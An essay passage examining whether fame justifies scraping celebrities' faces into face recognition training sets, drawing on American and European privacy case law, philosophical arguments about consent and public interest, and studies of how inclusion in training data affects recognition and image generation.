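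A person's newsworthiness does not justify every method of photographing them. Ron Galella, a freelance photographer, pursued Jacqueline Onassis, the widow of President Kennedy, for years. He bribed doormen for information about her movements, came uncomfortably close in a power boat while she was swimming, and jumped into her son's path as the boy rode his bicycle. In *Galella v. Onassis* (1973), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed that she was a public figure and open to news coverage. It still upheld an order against him because her daily activities had very little public importance and did not justify constant surveillance. The court wrote that the interference could be "no greater than that necessary" to protect the public interest.

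The appeal judges also reduced the distance Galella had to keep from Onassis from 50 yards to 25 feet, and left him free to take and sell pictures of her for news coverage. They relied on New York's rules against harassment and did not decide whether the state's privacy law would have led to the same result. A later judgment in the dispute went somewhat further, noting that "systematic public surveillance" could amount to a plan to intrude on someone's privacy, according to Inforrm (2010), a blog on media law. Onassis could no longer stop people from photographing her in public, but she could still object to how they did it.

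### Faces worth money

Fame can also give a person a stronger claim. The right of publicity lets people control commercial uses of their identity, and it is most valuable to those whose faces help sell products. It overlaps with the privacy tort of appropriation. SeltzerWiki's *False Light and Publicity* reproduces the Institute's comments on that tort, which describe an interest in "the exclusive use of his own identity" and compare it to property. A person can license this interest to someone else, as an actor does in an endorsement, although licensing makes little sense for a privacy interest.

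American courts have sometimes defined identity very broadly. Post and Rothman list cases in which judges allowed claims over a robot that brought a television presenter to mind, an imitation of a singer's voice, and a red car associated with a racing driver. None of these used the person's actual face. Few private citizens could bring such a claim, because hardly anyone would recognise them from such indirect references.

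The right has limits that protect the press. New York's statute makes it an offence to use a living person's portrait for advertising or trade without written consent. Sidis lost his claim under it because the Second Circuit held that a magazine reporting facts does not use a picture for "trade", even if it hopes to profit. California's statute exempts political campaigns and coverage of news, public affairs and sports. A celebrity therefore can't use this right to stop a newspaper from printing her picture, but she can usually stop a soap company from putting it on packaging.

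States differ on whether appropriation requires a commercial use. In its comments, the Institute extends appropriation to people who use a likeness for their own purposes without seeking money, but notes that some legislatures have limited it to commercial uses. University researchers could, in principle, be liable under the broader rule.

### The European line

The European Court of Human Rights handles the same conflicts by weighing the right to private life (Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights) against freedom of expression (Article 10). Princess Caroline of Monaco spent years trying to stop German magazines from printing pictures of her shopping, riding and on holiday. German courts treated her as a figure of contemporary society "par excellence", who had to tolerate most photographs taken in public places.

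Caroline von Hannover won in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of von Hannover v. Germany* (2004). The judges held that classifying her as a public figure was not enough to justify intruding on her private life, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Court of Human Rights*. They gave most weight to whether the pictures contributed to "a debate of general interest". *von Hannover v Germany*, a summary by the barristers' chambers 5RB, explains that the public had no legitimate interest in where she was or how she generally behaved in private, even when others could see her. One judge, Cabral Barreto, thought the public did have a right to be informed about her life, but he also found a violation (*Case of von Hannover v. Germany*, 2004).

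Eight years later, she lost in the European Court of Human Rights in *Von Hannover v Germany* (2012). The German courts had by then barred some holiday pictures but allowed one that accompanied a report on the illness of her father, Prince Rainier. The judges accepted that the German courts had carefully weighed her right to privacy against the press's freedom of expression.

On the same day the Court decided *Axel Springer v. Germany*, in which the newspaper Bild had reported a television actor's arrest over cocaine. The German courts had banned the reports, and a majority of 12 judges found that this violated the newspaper's freedom of expression. They considered six things:

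1. whether the report contributed to a debate of general interest;
2. how well known the person was, and what the report was about;
3. how the person had behaved towards the media before;
4. how the newspaper got the information, and whether it was true;
5. the content, form and consequences of the report;
6. how severe the penalty was.

Fame is part of one item on this list. A European public figure loses the claim to stop publication only to the extent that the balance favours the publisher, and the purpose of that loss is to inform public debate. The actor's case also shows that people can weaken their claim by their earlier conduct, as he did by talking to the press about his private life.

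In *Reklos and Davourlis v. Greece* (2009), a photographer at a private clinic took pictures of a newborn baby without asking the parents, and the clinic refused to hand over the negatives. The Court found a violation of Article 8 even though the pictures had not been published. It reasoned that control over one's image usually means being able to refuse publication, but also includes being able to object when someone else records, keeps or reproduces the image. The Court left room for recording people without consent on public-interest grounds in some circumstances, but observed that the baby was not a public or newsworthy figure.

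### Whether the reasons reach a face template

Dataset makers could build a respectable argument from these cases. Journalists have to gather material before they can publish it, and a newspaper that may print a minister's photograph must also be free to keep a file of such photographs. A reporter could use face templates to search thousands of photographs from a lobbyist's parties for members of parliament who had been guests. Researchers inform the public too, and the American Law Institute counts education as a legitimate concern alongside news. Its example is a newspaper article on the Indian rope trick, illustrated with a picture of a magician. Commercial motives need not defeat the argument, since the Second Circuit thought it unimportant why The New Yorker had pursued Sidis.

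Another argument is based on proportion. If the law allowed a national magazine to describe Sidis's bedroom, it seems odd to prohibit a researcher from turning his photograph into a template that no reader will ever see.

The judges in *Sidis* allowed the exposure because the public learned what had become of a famous prodigy. But nobody learns anything about an actor's work or conduct from her template. In 1980 another American appeals court, in a passage quoted by Gurney, described the part of the constitutional privilege that covers public figures as a privilege "to publish or broadcast facts, events, and information". A template may technically be information about a person, but its purpose is to let a machine match her face, and the makers of a training set do not publish it to tell anyone about her.

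The two reasons in *Gertz* also apply poorly to face scraping. An actor can go on television to deny a false story, but a face template contains no allegation for her to deny. Her access to the media might help her shame a university into withdrawing a dataset, but it would not remove the copies already made.

Voluntary exposure is a better candidate for justifying scraping, because actors and politicians do choose careers in which people photograph them. But in *Gertz*, the U.S. Supreme Court was describing exposure to the risk of false statements, and for most public figures it limited that exposure to the controversy they had joined. A face template can't be limited in the same way, because one computed from a picture of a professor giving evidence to a committee can also match a picture of her outside a clinic. The Court described the most famous people as public figures "for all purposes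 and in all contexts," but this phrase determined which defamation claims needed proof of actual malice. Whether choosing fame amounts to moral permission for other uses is a separate question.

The worry about self-censorship applies more readily to face images. If officials could sue anyone who kept and searched photographs of them, some reporting would stop, so the reasoning in *Sullivan* would be a good reason to protect the reporter with the party pictures. It gives much less support to a collection of actors' faces used to train general recognition software. The makers of that collection are not criticising the actors, so a lawsuit would not silence any criticism.

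A dataset maker may still escape liability under these doctrines for reasons unrelated to fame. For the tort of publicity given to private life, the Institute requires communication to the public at large, or to enough people that the matter is bound to become public. Computing a template in a laboratory communicates nothing to the public. Releasing pictures from a premiere does, but repeating what a person has left open to the public eye normally creates no liability. Both points apply equally to an unknown pedestrian whose photograph appeared in a newspaper, so if they were enough to justify face datasets, makers would not have needed to choose celebrities.

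*Galella* gives critics of scraping limited support, because scraping does not put a photographer in anyone's path and training a network does not involve following anyone. The comparison is closer when someone uses the finished system, or a database of named templates, to track where a person has been. The Institute's remarks on people who return to private life are also relevant to this use. It treats revealing a person's present identity and location as "a quite different problem" from retelling an old public record, and recognition software can reveal both facts about a forgotten child star.

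Appropriation fits the facts better, although a claim would face difficulties. A company that improves its product with an actor's pictures has used her likeness for its own benefit, in the ordinary sense. But American courts usually excuse incidental uses and look for a use that takes advantage of the person's reputation or commercial value. In a large training set, she is one of many people in the labelled photographs, and as many pictures of an unknown person would be nearly as useful. The claim would be stronger against a company whose software was built to name celebrities, as Microsoft's was, because that product depends on their fame.

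In Europe, dataset makers cannot defend themselves by saying that they published nothing about the person, because *Reklos* extends control over an image to recording and keeping it. They would need to justify the collection on the public-interest grounds that the court allowed, and after the first *Von Hannover* judgment, fame alone would not be enough. Data protection law adds further requirements, as do biometric statutes in parts of the United States, where companies have also raised free-speech defences.

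The case for transfer is strongest where the face helps someone find out what a powerful person did. The reporter searching for a lobbyist's guests can say what the public stands to learn about each politician she identifies. An auditor who tests commercial software for errors using legislators' official portraits also does valuable work, but the public learns about the software rather than the legislators. The portraits are convenient because they are already published with names, and the auditor would learn as much from volunteers with equally varied faces.

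## The moral arguments for and against treating fame as permission

A dataset maker whom nobody can sue may still have wronged the people in the dataset. Most people think others should ask before making lasting use of their faces, and would think so even if no court enforced it. The moral argument from public-figure status is that famous people have lost this moral claim to be asked.

Fame might eliminate a person's claim against the use of her face, or only weaken it. If fame eliminates the claim, a dataset maker needs no reason to use an actor's face, just as nobody needs a reason to read her published interviews. If fame only weakens it, a good reason outweighs her claim more easily than it would outweigh a schoolteacher's, but the maker still needs that reason and probably still owes her something, such as removing her pictures if she objects.

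### Waiver

The most familiar argument for the practice runs as follows:

1. A person can give up a claim over her image by choosing to.
2. People who pursue a career in front of cameras choose to give up that claim.
3. Therefore nobody wrongs them by collecting and using pictures of their faces without asking.

People can give up such claims, as photography models do when they sign a release. An actor who has signed nothing could only have done so tacitly, which is hard to show. Political philosophers have argued about tacit consent for centuries, because hardly anyone has expressly agreed to obey a government.

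Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, took consenting to mean giving someone else a special right to act where only you are normally free to act. A person has to do it intentionally and voluntarily. In his example, the chairman of a company's board announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks whether anyone objects. The members who stay silent have consented. Simmons thought that silence counts as consent only under five conditions:

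1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. She has a reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do it.
3. She knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely bad consequences for her.

A chairman who told dissenters to cut off an arm at the elbow would learn nothing from their silence.

An actor who posed for photographers at a premiere in 2005 agreed to let them take her picture and sell it to newspapers. But Labeled Faces in the Wild did not appear until two years later, and she had almost certainly never heard of anyone training software on press photographs. Her silence is not evidence that she consented to that use, because nobody asked her or gave her a deadline for objecting, and even if she had guessed what was coming, she would not have known whom to write to.

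An actor in 2026 knows much more. Solove and Hartzog (2025) recount in *The Great Scrape* how Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police, collected more than three billion images before a New York Times journalist exposed it. Lawsuits and regulatory action followed around the world. Anyone who follows the news now knows that strangers copy photographs in bulk. Some philosophers also think Simmons requires too much knowledge, and that it is enough if we could reasonably expect someone to know what she was agreeing to. On that view, an actor who starts her career today cannot plead ignorance of scraping.

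But people can know that a practice exists without knowing that anyone has offered them a choice about it. The board members knew that the chairman wanted an answer, whereas the actor generally doesn't know which companies and universities are copying her pictures, when they will finish, or where to send an objection. As Solove and Hartzog point out, a right to opt out means little to people who don't know who the scrapers are. If one company did send her a form and a deadline, her failure to reply might count as consent, but only to that company.

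She could try to refuse everyone at once by giving up acting. Simmons considered the similar idea that people consent to a state by not emigrating. He thought that even if the state formally offered them the choice and helped the poor to leave, losing home, family and friends might be a disaster for most people, "if only a small one", so staying might not show consent. Leaving a profession is usually easier than leaving a country, especially for someone who has yet to get a part. Of the conditions for consent, a newcomer in 2026 therefore probably comes closest to meeting the one that refusing must not be too great a burden. Quitting would not work as a refusal for an established star, because scrapers could still collect her old pictures online.

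A defender might answer that actors love publicity and would have agreed if asked. Simmons separates actual consent from behaviour that merely suggests someone would have consented. For example, you don't have permission to take a neighbour's car just because he would have lent it to you. The defender is also guessing that actors would have agreed, which dataset makers could have checked by asking a few dozen of them.

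Simmons discusses another kind of act that can bind people who never agreed to anything. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions because she is taking advantage of an arrangement that other people keep up. By analogy, actors live off public attention, so it would be unfair of them to enjoy its benefits and then object when it takes an unwelcome form. This is a better argument than waiver, and it explains why few people sympathise with a star who courts photographers and then complains about an unflattering picture. But a duty of fairness is owed to the other participants, who here are the photographers, magazines and fans. A dataset maker has usually done nothing for the actor's career, so it is hard to see what the actor owes the dataset maker in return.

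### Assumption of risk

A defender can appeal to risk instead of agreement. People who choose a career knowing it carries a danger have no grounds for complaint when that danger occurs. Unwanted use of their pictures by strangers is a well-known danger for famous people, so they have no grounds for complaint when their faces turn up in a dataset.

Ordinary morality has some room for this. A footballer who breaks his leg in a fair tackle has no grievance against the tackler. However, that is because tackling is part of the game he agreed to play. A cyclist who leaves her bicycle in a street popular with thieves has also taken a known risk, and her friends may call her careless, but the thief still wrongs her. The size of a risk bears on whether she was prudent, and has no bearing on whether somebody else was entitled to bring the harm about. Scraping, like theft and unlike bad weather, is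 something that a person decides to do. (Copying a picture does leave the actor with everything she had before, or so one might think, but that is a separate argument.)

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered an example that helps the defenders more. As *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* explains, visitors to a park may pass a notice that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. They typically go in to enjoy themselves, not to take on an obligation. Raz thought that people can consent without aiming to bind themselves, provided they believe that their behaviour will change what others may do and that observers will understand it that way.

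Suppose the organisers of a premiere announce on a sign at the start of the red carpet that researchers will use the evening's photographs to train face recognition software. An actor who read the sign and walked on would have a weak complaint about that use, even if she had come only to promote her film. Her complaint would be stronger if her contract obliged her to attend. General news coverage of scraping is a poor substitute for the sign, because she wouldn't learn from it that anyone will treat her next public appearance as agreement.

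The argument from risk also has the odd consequence that scraping becomes more acceptable the more people do it, because awareness of the danger is supposed to remove the complaint. The makers of the earliest datasets, which took everyone by surprise, would have wronged the people in them, while later makers could treat the bad publicity about those datasets as fair warning. Solove and Hartzog object that people cannot plan around the possibility that anything they share may end up in some unknown system. This is less true of film stars, who have agents and lawyers to plan for them, but no lawyer in 2005 could have advised a client on uses that hardly anyone had thought of.

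Knowing the risk does weaken part of a celebrity's complaint. An actor who has read about scraping for years cannot claim that it betrayed her trust or surprised her, and betrayal and surprise were a large part of what upset people about the early datasets. Her objection to the use itself is just as strong.

### Nothing further to lose

Defenders can also set aside the famous person's choices and look only at what scraping takes from her:

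1. Using someone's picture wrongs her only if it takes away privacy that she still has.
2. Anyone can find a famous person's face online, and millions of people already know it.
3. Therefore copying it into a dataset does not wrong her.

If being publicly visible is enough to make a face available for scraping, then the faces of child actors and disaster victims are as available as those of people who sought fame. The argument from visibility is also relatively strong for faces. Hartzog (2019), in *The Public Information Fallacy*, quotes a 1987 article by Richard Wilkins, who wrote that society cannot realistically treat a person's appearance, height or weight as private because nobody can hide them from public view.

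Hartzog, a law professor, shows how casually people use the argument. In 2016 Danish researchers released data they had scraped from the profiles of nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including answers to questions about drugs and sex, without removing identifying details. When critics objected, one of the researchers replied that the data was already public. Hartzog thinks such replies settle very little because "public" has no fixed meaning. Some people call information public if anyone could get it, others if many people know it, and others if it is of interest to society. Officials also designate some records as public. Other people use "public" to mean whatever is not private, which assumes what they need to prove.

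This criticism is more damaging to the OkCupid researchers than to the makers of a celebrity dataset. A film star's publicity portrait is easy to find and widely known, and her fans are interested in it. Hartzog himself says he does not object to "public figure" as a legal term. Some other objections to scraping also apply poorly to famous people. Xiao argues in *Bad Bots* that people who post photographs of themselves keep a privacy interest in them because they post in an environment of obscurity and trust. That argument is weaker for a film star, who has little obscurity left.

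Nobody knows the numbers in a celebrity's face template, and her fans have no interest in them. The template is public only in the sense that someone with the right software could compute it from a picture. Hartzog considers this hypothetical access the most troublesome kind for privacy.

He also describes the case of Oliver Sipple, who had a lot to lose from the publication of a fact that many people already knew. In 1975 Sipple intervened when a woman tried to shoot President Ford, and newspapers then reported that Sipple was gay. Hundreds of people in several cities knew this, but his parents, brothers and sisters did not. A California court dismissed his privacy claim because the fact was already in the public domain. Even if the court was right about the law, the reports harmed Sipple by telling people he had not told, so a fact known to one audience can still do damage when it reaches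 another.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, one of Hanley's co-authors, has built a theory of privacy called contextual integrity around this observation. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. A doctor may properly send a patient's test result to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. A description of a flow must specify the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. The table compares how a newspaper and a dataset maker use a photograph from a premiere.

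| | As a press photograph | As a training image |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | A photographer or picture agency | A website or search engine, often unaware of the copying |
| Recipient | Editors, then readers | The dataset's makers, then anyone who obtains a copy |
| Subject | An actor attending a premiere | The same actor, as one labelled face among thousands |
| Type of information | How she looked at a particular event | Features that help software tell faces apart |
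| Terms | She poses, the agency sells the picture, and the film gets publicity | Nobody asks her, and she gets nothing in return |

Only the person pictured stays the same. A defender of scraping could dispute the row on type of information, since the dataset's maker copies exactly what the newspaper printed. But a laboratory that crops out the premiere and keeps the face clearly wants something different from what the readers wanted.

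Scraping for machine learning also changes what public figures get in return for the use of their images. Solove and Hartzog note that website owners generally welcome search engines, which copy their pages but bring them visitors, while scraping to extract data brings them nothing. Similarly, a search engine that copies an actor's portrait helps people find her films, but a training set does not.

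Critics have objected that this theory favours the status quo. If existing norms decide what is acceptable, anything new looks like a violation, even if people later come to value it. Newspaper photography violated the norms of the 1890s, as Warren and Brandeis complained, but few people would want to be without it now.

Nissenbaum accepts that her theory starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, but she argues that a new practice can overcome it by better serving either general moral and political values or the purposes of the setting. Whoever breaches the old norms therefore bears the burden of proof. A film archive that used face recognition to name the actors in uncaptioned stills could probably meet that burden, because it would help people learn more about films and the people in them. General recognition software does not serve the purposes of film publicity, so its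 makers would have to appeal to wider benefits.

A more awkward problem for the theory is that norms change. Computer scientists have been scraping well-known faces for about two decades. If a norm is just what people in a setting regularly do, scraping may now be a norm, which would make it acceptable under the theory. Researchers could also say that the relevant setting is computer science, where reusing web images has long been normal. Supporters of the theory need a way to tell a norm from a habit that only one side has adopted. One reasonable test is whether the actors and photographers accept the practice too, but this brings back the question of consent that the argument was supposed to avoid.

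Other critics deny that scraping changes anything important. Solove and Hartzog quote the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describing scraping as automated web browsing that records what a human visitor could record by hand. By that reasoning, if a student may save a hundred pictures of an actor, a program may too. Solove and Hartzog reply that automation makes collection so easy that it becomes different in kind, since a company like Clearview could never have built its database manually.

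How far scraping exceeds what a person could do by hand depends on the size of the dataset. If a person takes ten seconds to find and save a picture, collecting the 58,797 images in PubFig would take about 163 hours, or four working weeks. Collecting the 265 million images for WebFace260M would take one person nearly 370 years of full-time work. Scale is therefore a very strong objection to WebFace260M but has almost no force against PubFig. A critic of PubFig would have to object to what its makers did with the pictures, whether or not they used a program to fetch them.

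The argument that fame amounts to permission establishes that a film star has no serious complaint against someone who merely looks at her publicity portrait or keeps a copy, but a new use of the portrait may still harm her. Some legal scholars think privacy advocates exaggerate the harm in exposing what people have already shown in public. How much harm a training set does is largely an empirical question.

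### Public interest

The public-interest argument is that some valuable work requires pictures of public figures, and that researchers may do this work without asking because the benefit to the public outweighs any claim those people may still have over their images.

Solove and Hartzog criticize scraping but have some sympathy for this argument. They oppose a total ban because journalists and researchers depend on scraping, and a ban would protect the large companies that already have plenty of data. The Oxford team gave a similar reason for building VGGFace. Solove and Hartzog propose treating the scraping of personal data as a privilege, open only to those who can show that it serves the public interest. They would require that the scraping not create an unreasonable risk of harm, and that its benefits to society outweigh the risks and at least match the benefits to the scraper. They also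 want a fair and open process for deciding which uses qualify, and ordinary privacy protections for scraped data where workable.

It is unclear how Solove and Hartzog would treat a university's face dataset. They suggest that lawmakers might exempt academic scraping from some rules, but they also give "no scraping for biometric purposes" as an example of a flat prohibition lawmakers could adopt. They insist on specific evidence of benefit, so a general assurance that face recognition keeps people safe would not be enough.

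Studies of the media are a promising case. Hanley and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of face datasets, say that detecting demographic bias in the media is one of their good uses. They cite Google's work on how rarely women appear on screen and an analysis of ten years of American cable news. A researcher can count women on screen without knowing who they are, but she needs labelled pictures of two senators to measure whether a channel shows one more than the other. She also has a good reason not to ask permission, because a senator who suspected the results would embarrass him could withdraw and ruin the study. The same reasoning applies to a reporter who uses face recognition to find out which politicians attended a lobbyist's parties.

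The case is even better for detecting faked videos of political leaders. One way to detect them is to have software learn how a particular leader's face and head move when she speaks, then check whether a suspicious video matches. The software needs footage of that leader, and footage of volunteers can't replace it. Most leaders would presumably be glad to help, so researchers would usually lose little by asking. If a president refused, voters would still have a strong interest in knowing whether a video of her was genuine.

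In each of these cases, the researcher uses a face because of whose face it is. That reason would justify a collection of several hundred politicians' faces controlled by people with a specific project, but not CelebA, which contains images of 10,177 celebrities and labels features such as double chins.

A dataset maker could reply that the software that recognises senators had to be trained on somebody's face, and that actors' faces served this purpose. The benefit is real, even if it is indirect. But the actors are then in the training set because there are so many pictures of them, not because anyone is studying them, so their status as public figures is no longer part of the justification. If the benefit is large enough to justify using their faces without asking, it would also justify using a private person's face on the same or slightly stricter terms.

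A dataset creator who releases face images to everyone cannot promise that people will use them for the public good. Hanley and colleagues report that companies obtained the MegaFace dataset even though 69% of its images carried licences that prohibited commercial use. A creator who appeals to the public interest should therefore expect to control who gets the data and to explain why the project needs each group of people in the data.

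### Using famous people to spare private ones

The lesser-evil argument is the most modest of the five and perhaps the most decent:

1. Face recognition research has to use somebody's face.
2. Inclusion costs famous people less than it costs private people.
3. Someone who must impose a burden should impose it on those who will suffer least.
4. Therefore researchers should use famous people.

If a research team had to choose between publicity photographs of 2,000 film stars and the family albums of 2,000 strangers, most people would surely tell it to take the film stars. MegaFace used the albums of Flickr users instead, and it is hard to see that as an improvement on VGGFace, which used photographs of celebrities.

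It is doubtful that researchers ever face this choice. They might recruit volunteers, license pictures or generate artificial faces, and if any of these would work, nobody has to bear the burden unwillingly. A dataset maker who defends scraping as the lesser evil has to show that these alternatives would have failed.

The practice must also spare private people, and it has done so only in part. Microsoft's list of celebrities included people with fewer than ten web mentions, and searches for famous people also return pictures of their friends and spouses. Even a dataset of nobody but film stars would protect private people only from being in the training set. The finished network can compute face templates for anyone, so the people whom a shop or a police force identifies with it will mostly be private citizens, who may well care more about being identified than about whether their holiday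 pictures helped to train it.

It is unclear whether being included in a dataset harms famous people less than it harms others. They have less obscurity to lose and can afford lawyers, but more people want to stalk or impersonate them. The same people also tend to be included repeatedly, because each new team starts from the same film database or borrows an earlier team's list of names. Small harms to an actor may therefore add up across datasets.

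Even if using famous people's faces is the lesser evil, those people still have a claim against the dataset maker. A man who breaks a stranger's window to rescue a child from a fire is right to do so, but he should still offer to pay for the glass. A dataset maker who says that using actors was the least bad option concedes that it was bad for the actors, so it would be strange to refuse when one of them asks to be removed.

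### Officials, entertainers and people in the news

Philosophers writing about the privacy of public figures have mostly focused on politicians. *The Political Privacy Dilemma* (Devine, 2023) quotes Dennis Thompson, a leading writer on the ethics of public office, who held that officials' private lives deserve protection because every citizen's privacy has value, but that officials should expect less protection than other citizens because a democracy has to hold them to account. In *Private Life and Public Office* (2010), Thompson also complained that debate about officials' personal lives takes up too much public attention and distorts political discussion.

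Others agree that politicians give up some privacy but find it hard to say how much. The foreword to a paper by Lichtenberg (2012) states that candidates must give up "a degree, perhaps even a large degree, of privacy" but leaves open how much and for how long. The British public seems similarly divided. In a 2006 survey that Devine cites, 26% of respondents thought members of parliament and ministers should have the right to keep their private lives private, and 24% thought they should accept media examination of every aspect of their lives. That leaves about half who wanted some scrutiny, but with limits.

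Officials warrant scrutiny because they have power over other people, and this reason applies to facts that bear on how they use that power. In 2021 a newspaper published leaked security footage of Matt Hancock, the British health secretary, embracing an aide while his government was telling people to keep their distance. Clark (2021), a graduate student in philosophy, thought that the leak had wronged him in some way, but she had complete sympathy with the public's anger. These views are compatible, because the footage showed voters that a minister was breaking his own rules, and this may have outweighed his claim against the leak without removing it. A template of his face would not have given voters that kind of information.

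Devine goes further than Thompson and argues that the public benefits when political leaders have privacy. Most capable people have made embarrassing mistakes by middle age, and some will stay out of politics if they expect newspapers to report them. The deterrent may be greater for women, because people judge their private conduct more harshly. He also thinks intrusion makes it harder for those in office to exercise good judgement. He concludes that there is some reason to give people more privacy protection when they enter politics, although other considerations may override it. His argument is about incentives, and he says it doesn't depend on whether anyone has actually stayed out of politics for this reason, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

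Devine's argument concerns facts about health, sex, family and religion, and a photograph of a minister at a podium reveals none of these. It is therefore a weak objection to including official portraits in a training set, but a much stronger one to a searchable collection of named face templates, which could be used to identify the minister in a photograph that a stranger took outside a clinic or a church.

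The best argument for using a public figure's face without permission is democratic accountability, but it applies to very few of the people in face datasets, who are largely entertainers. On the usual view, as Devine describes it, a politician's claim to privacy weakens as his power grows, so an actor, who governs no one, should have a stronger claim than a minister. The actor weakens her claim by seeking publicity and profiting from it, but she still has more ground to complain about a laboratory than about reporters and fans, whose attention is part of that bargain.

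People drawn into the news by accident have neither sought attention nor held power. *Privacy Ethical and Legal Considerations* (2021) distinguishes people who choose to live in the spotlight from ordinary citizens who stumble into it, and treats people who used to be well known as a separate group. It also distinguishes citizens who do something of public significance from those who do not. Sipple stumbled into the spotlight by doing something significant, so the public had good reason to learn who had helped to save the president, and newspapers had good reason to print his picture. But he had not sought publicity or held office, so a researcher who wanted his face for a training set would have had no better excuse for using it than for using the face of anyone else in the crowd.

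## What being in a training set does to the person

Someone may object to being in a training set for any of four reasons. Face recognition software may identify her more easily because it trained on her pictures. An image generator may be able to produce her likeness. Her pictures may help build tools that companies and governments use on other people. Collecting her pictures may have wronged her even if it did no measurable damage. Researchers have tested recognition and imitation directly, with mixed results, while the effect on other people is better documented.

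### Whether software recognises the person more easily

In *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, Dulhanty and Wong (2020) ran what they believed was the first test of whether software recognises people in its training data more accurately than other people. They used ArcFace, a leading open-source network, trained on a cleaned copy of MS-Celeb-1M with 5.2 million pictures of 93,431 people.

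Dulhanty and Wong ran a test that resembled a police search. They added one picture of a test subject to about a million pictures of strangers, then searched the collection with another picture of the same person. They took their subjects from VGGFace2, choosing 1,000 people who were also in ArcFace's training data and 1,000 who were not. Each group had equal numbers of men and women, with 50 pictures of each person. They hid each picture in the collection in turn and searched for it with that person's other 49, which gave 2.45 million searches per group.

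| Result of the search | People in the training data | People not in it |
|---|---|---|
| Right person ranked first | 79.71% | 75.73% |
| Right person in the top 10 | 90.82% | 86.58% |
| Right person in the top 100 | 92.72% | 89.22% |
| Ranked first, women only | 80.93% | 74.17% |
| Ranked first, men only | 78.50% | 77.30% |

The software identified people in its training data at a rate about four percentage points higher than people outside it. The gap was nearly seven points for women and about one for men. But the software still identified three-quarters of the people it had never trained on.

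Dulhanty and Wong tested one network with one training set, and they did not assign people to the two groups at random. People on Microsoft's list may have been better known and had clearer photographs. The researchers matched people by name, so a different spelling could have put someone in the wrong group. Some test pictures may also have been in the training data, since the makers of both datasets had scraped the web for celebrities.

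A better way to isolate the effect is to train the same kind of network with and without the people in the test. Wu, Tian and colleagues did this with six training methods in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data* (2024). Nearly half the people in the Labeled Faces in the Wild test (2,009) were also in MS1MV2, another cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. On that test and two harder ones with the same people, networks trained with the overlapping people scored on average only 0.01 to 0.13 points higher than networks trained without them.

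Even this small gain appeared only after Wu and colleagues merged folders that listed the same person under different labels, as with Arnold Schwarzenegger. Before that, four of the six networks did slightly better when trained without these people.

In these tests, the networks only had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person, and they already answered correctly more than 96% of the time. Border agencies use much stricter settings. Software declares a match when the similarity of two templates passes a threshold, and an operator who wants few false matches sets that threshold high. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds that only one in a million pairs of different people would pass. The network missed 1.38% of true matches when about nine in ten of the people in the test had also been in the training data, and 19.14% after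 the researchers removed those people from the test. Removing the same number of people at random made almost no difference.

Much of this fourteenfold gap comes from how the researchers set the threshold. The network rarely produced similar templates for two different people it had trained on, so a threshold of 0.34 was enough to prevent false matches when those people were in the test. Without them, the threshold had to rise to 0.53. A police force would presumably use one threshold for everyone, so holding it at 0.34 gives a fairer estimate of what inclusion might do to one person. At that threshold, the network missed 4.72% of true matches for people outside the training data, about 3.4 times the rate in the full test.

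This estimate may still be too high. Dai and colleagues did not retrain the network, and they describe their result as a bias in reported accuracy rather than a causal effect. The people missing from the training data may be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as poorer photographs, and removing other people at random does not rule this out.

The same experiment suggests that being in a training set could benefit a person. If a network separates its training faces more widely, it may be less likely to mistake one of those people for someone else, and a false match in a police search can be worse than a correct one.

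Inclusion also leaves a trace in the network. In *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, Öztürk and Marcel (2026) trained 180 networks on different numbers of people and measured how tightly the templates of each person's pictures clustered, both for people in the training data and for people outside it. After the longest training, they could use their best single measure to tell which of two people had been in the data almost every time if the network had trained on 1,000 people. With 100,000 people, about as many as in MS-Celeb-1M, the measure was right 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining four measures raised this to between 68% and 80%.

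If someone learns that a famous actor was in a dataset of famous actors, that alone does her no harm. She might even welcome such a test to find out whether a company had trained on her face, although at these success rates the result would be weak evidence.

### What image generators remember and imitate

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion train on billions of captioned pictures from the web and produce new pictures from written descriptions. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes memorisation, in which the generator reproduces a particular training image of a person, from imitation, in which it makes new pictures where that person is recognisable.

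Researchers detect memorisation with extraction tests, which try to get training images back out of a finished model. Carlini and colleagues introduced the standard test for this type of generator in 2023. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) and *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), it worked as follows:

1. Choose captions whose images appear many times in the training data.
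2. Generate 500 pictures from each caption.
3. Pick out near-duplicates, since a generator that keeps producing almost the same picture may be repeating one it has seen.
4. Check whether these candidates match training images.

*Responsible Diffusion* reports that Carlini's team recovered more than a thousand images, including some portraits. That total is weak evidence about faces, because 1,280 of the images came from generators trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The team also looked where they were most likely to find copies, so their success rate would greatly overstate the risk for an average photograph.

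Failing to extract a picture from a model does not prove that the picture is safe. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) calls extraction an imperfect tool for measuring memorisation and notes that measured rates are averages for particular procedures, models and datasets. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) showed that ordinary requests from unsuspecting users, as well as deliberate attacks, can reproduce memorised images.

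The 2023 test succeeded more often with images that had more copies in the training data. The risk therefore depends on how often the same photograph appears, rather than on how many different photographs of a person exist. A film star may have thousands of portraits, only a few of them widely copied, while a crime victim's only published photograph may appear on hundreds of news sites. The generator could be more likely to memorise the victim's photograph than most of the star's, and the victim's family would probably mind more.

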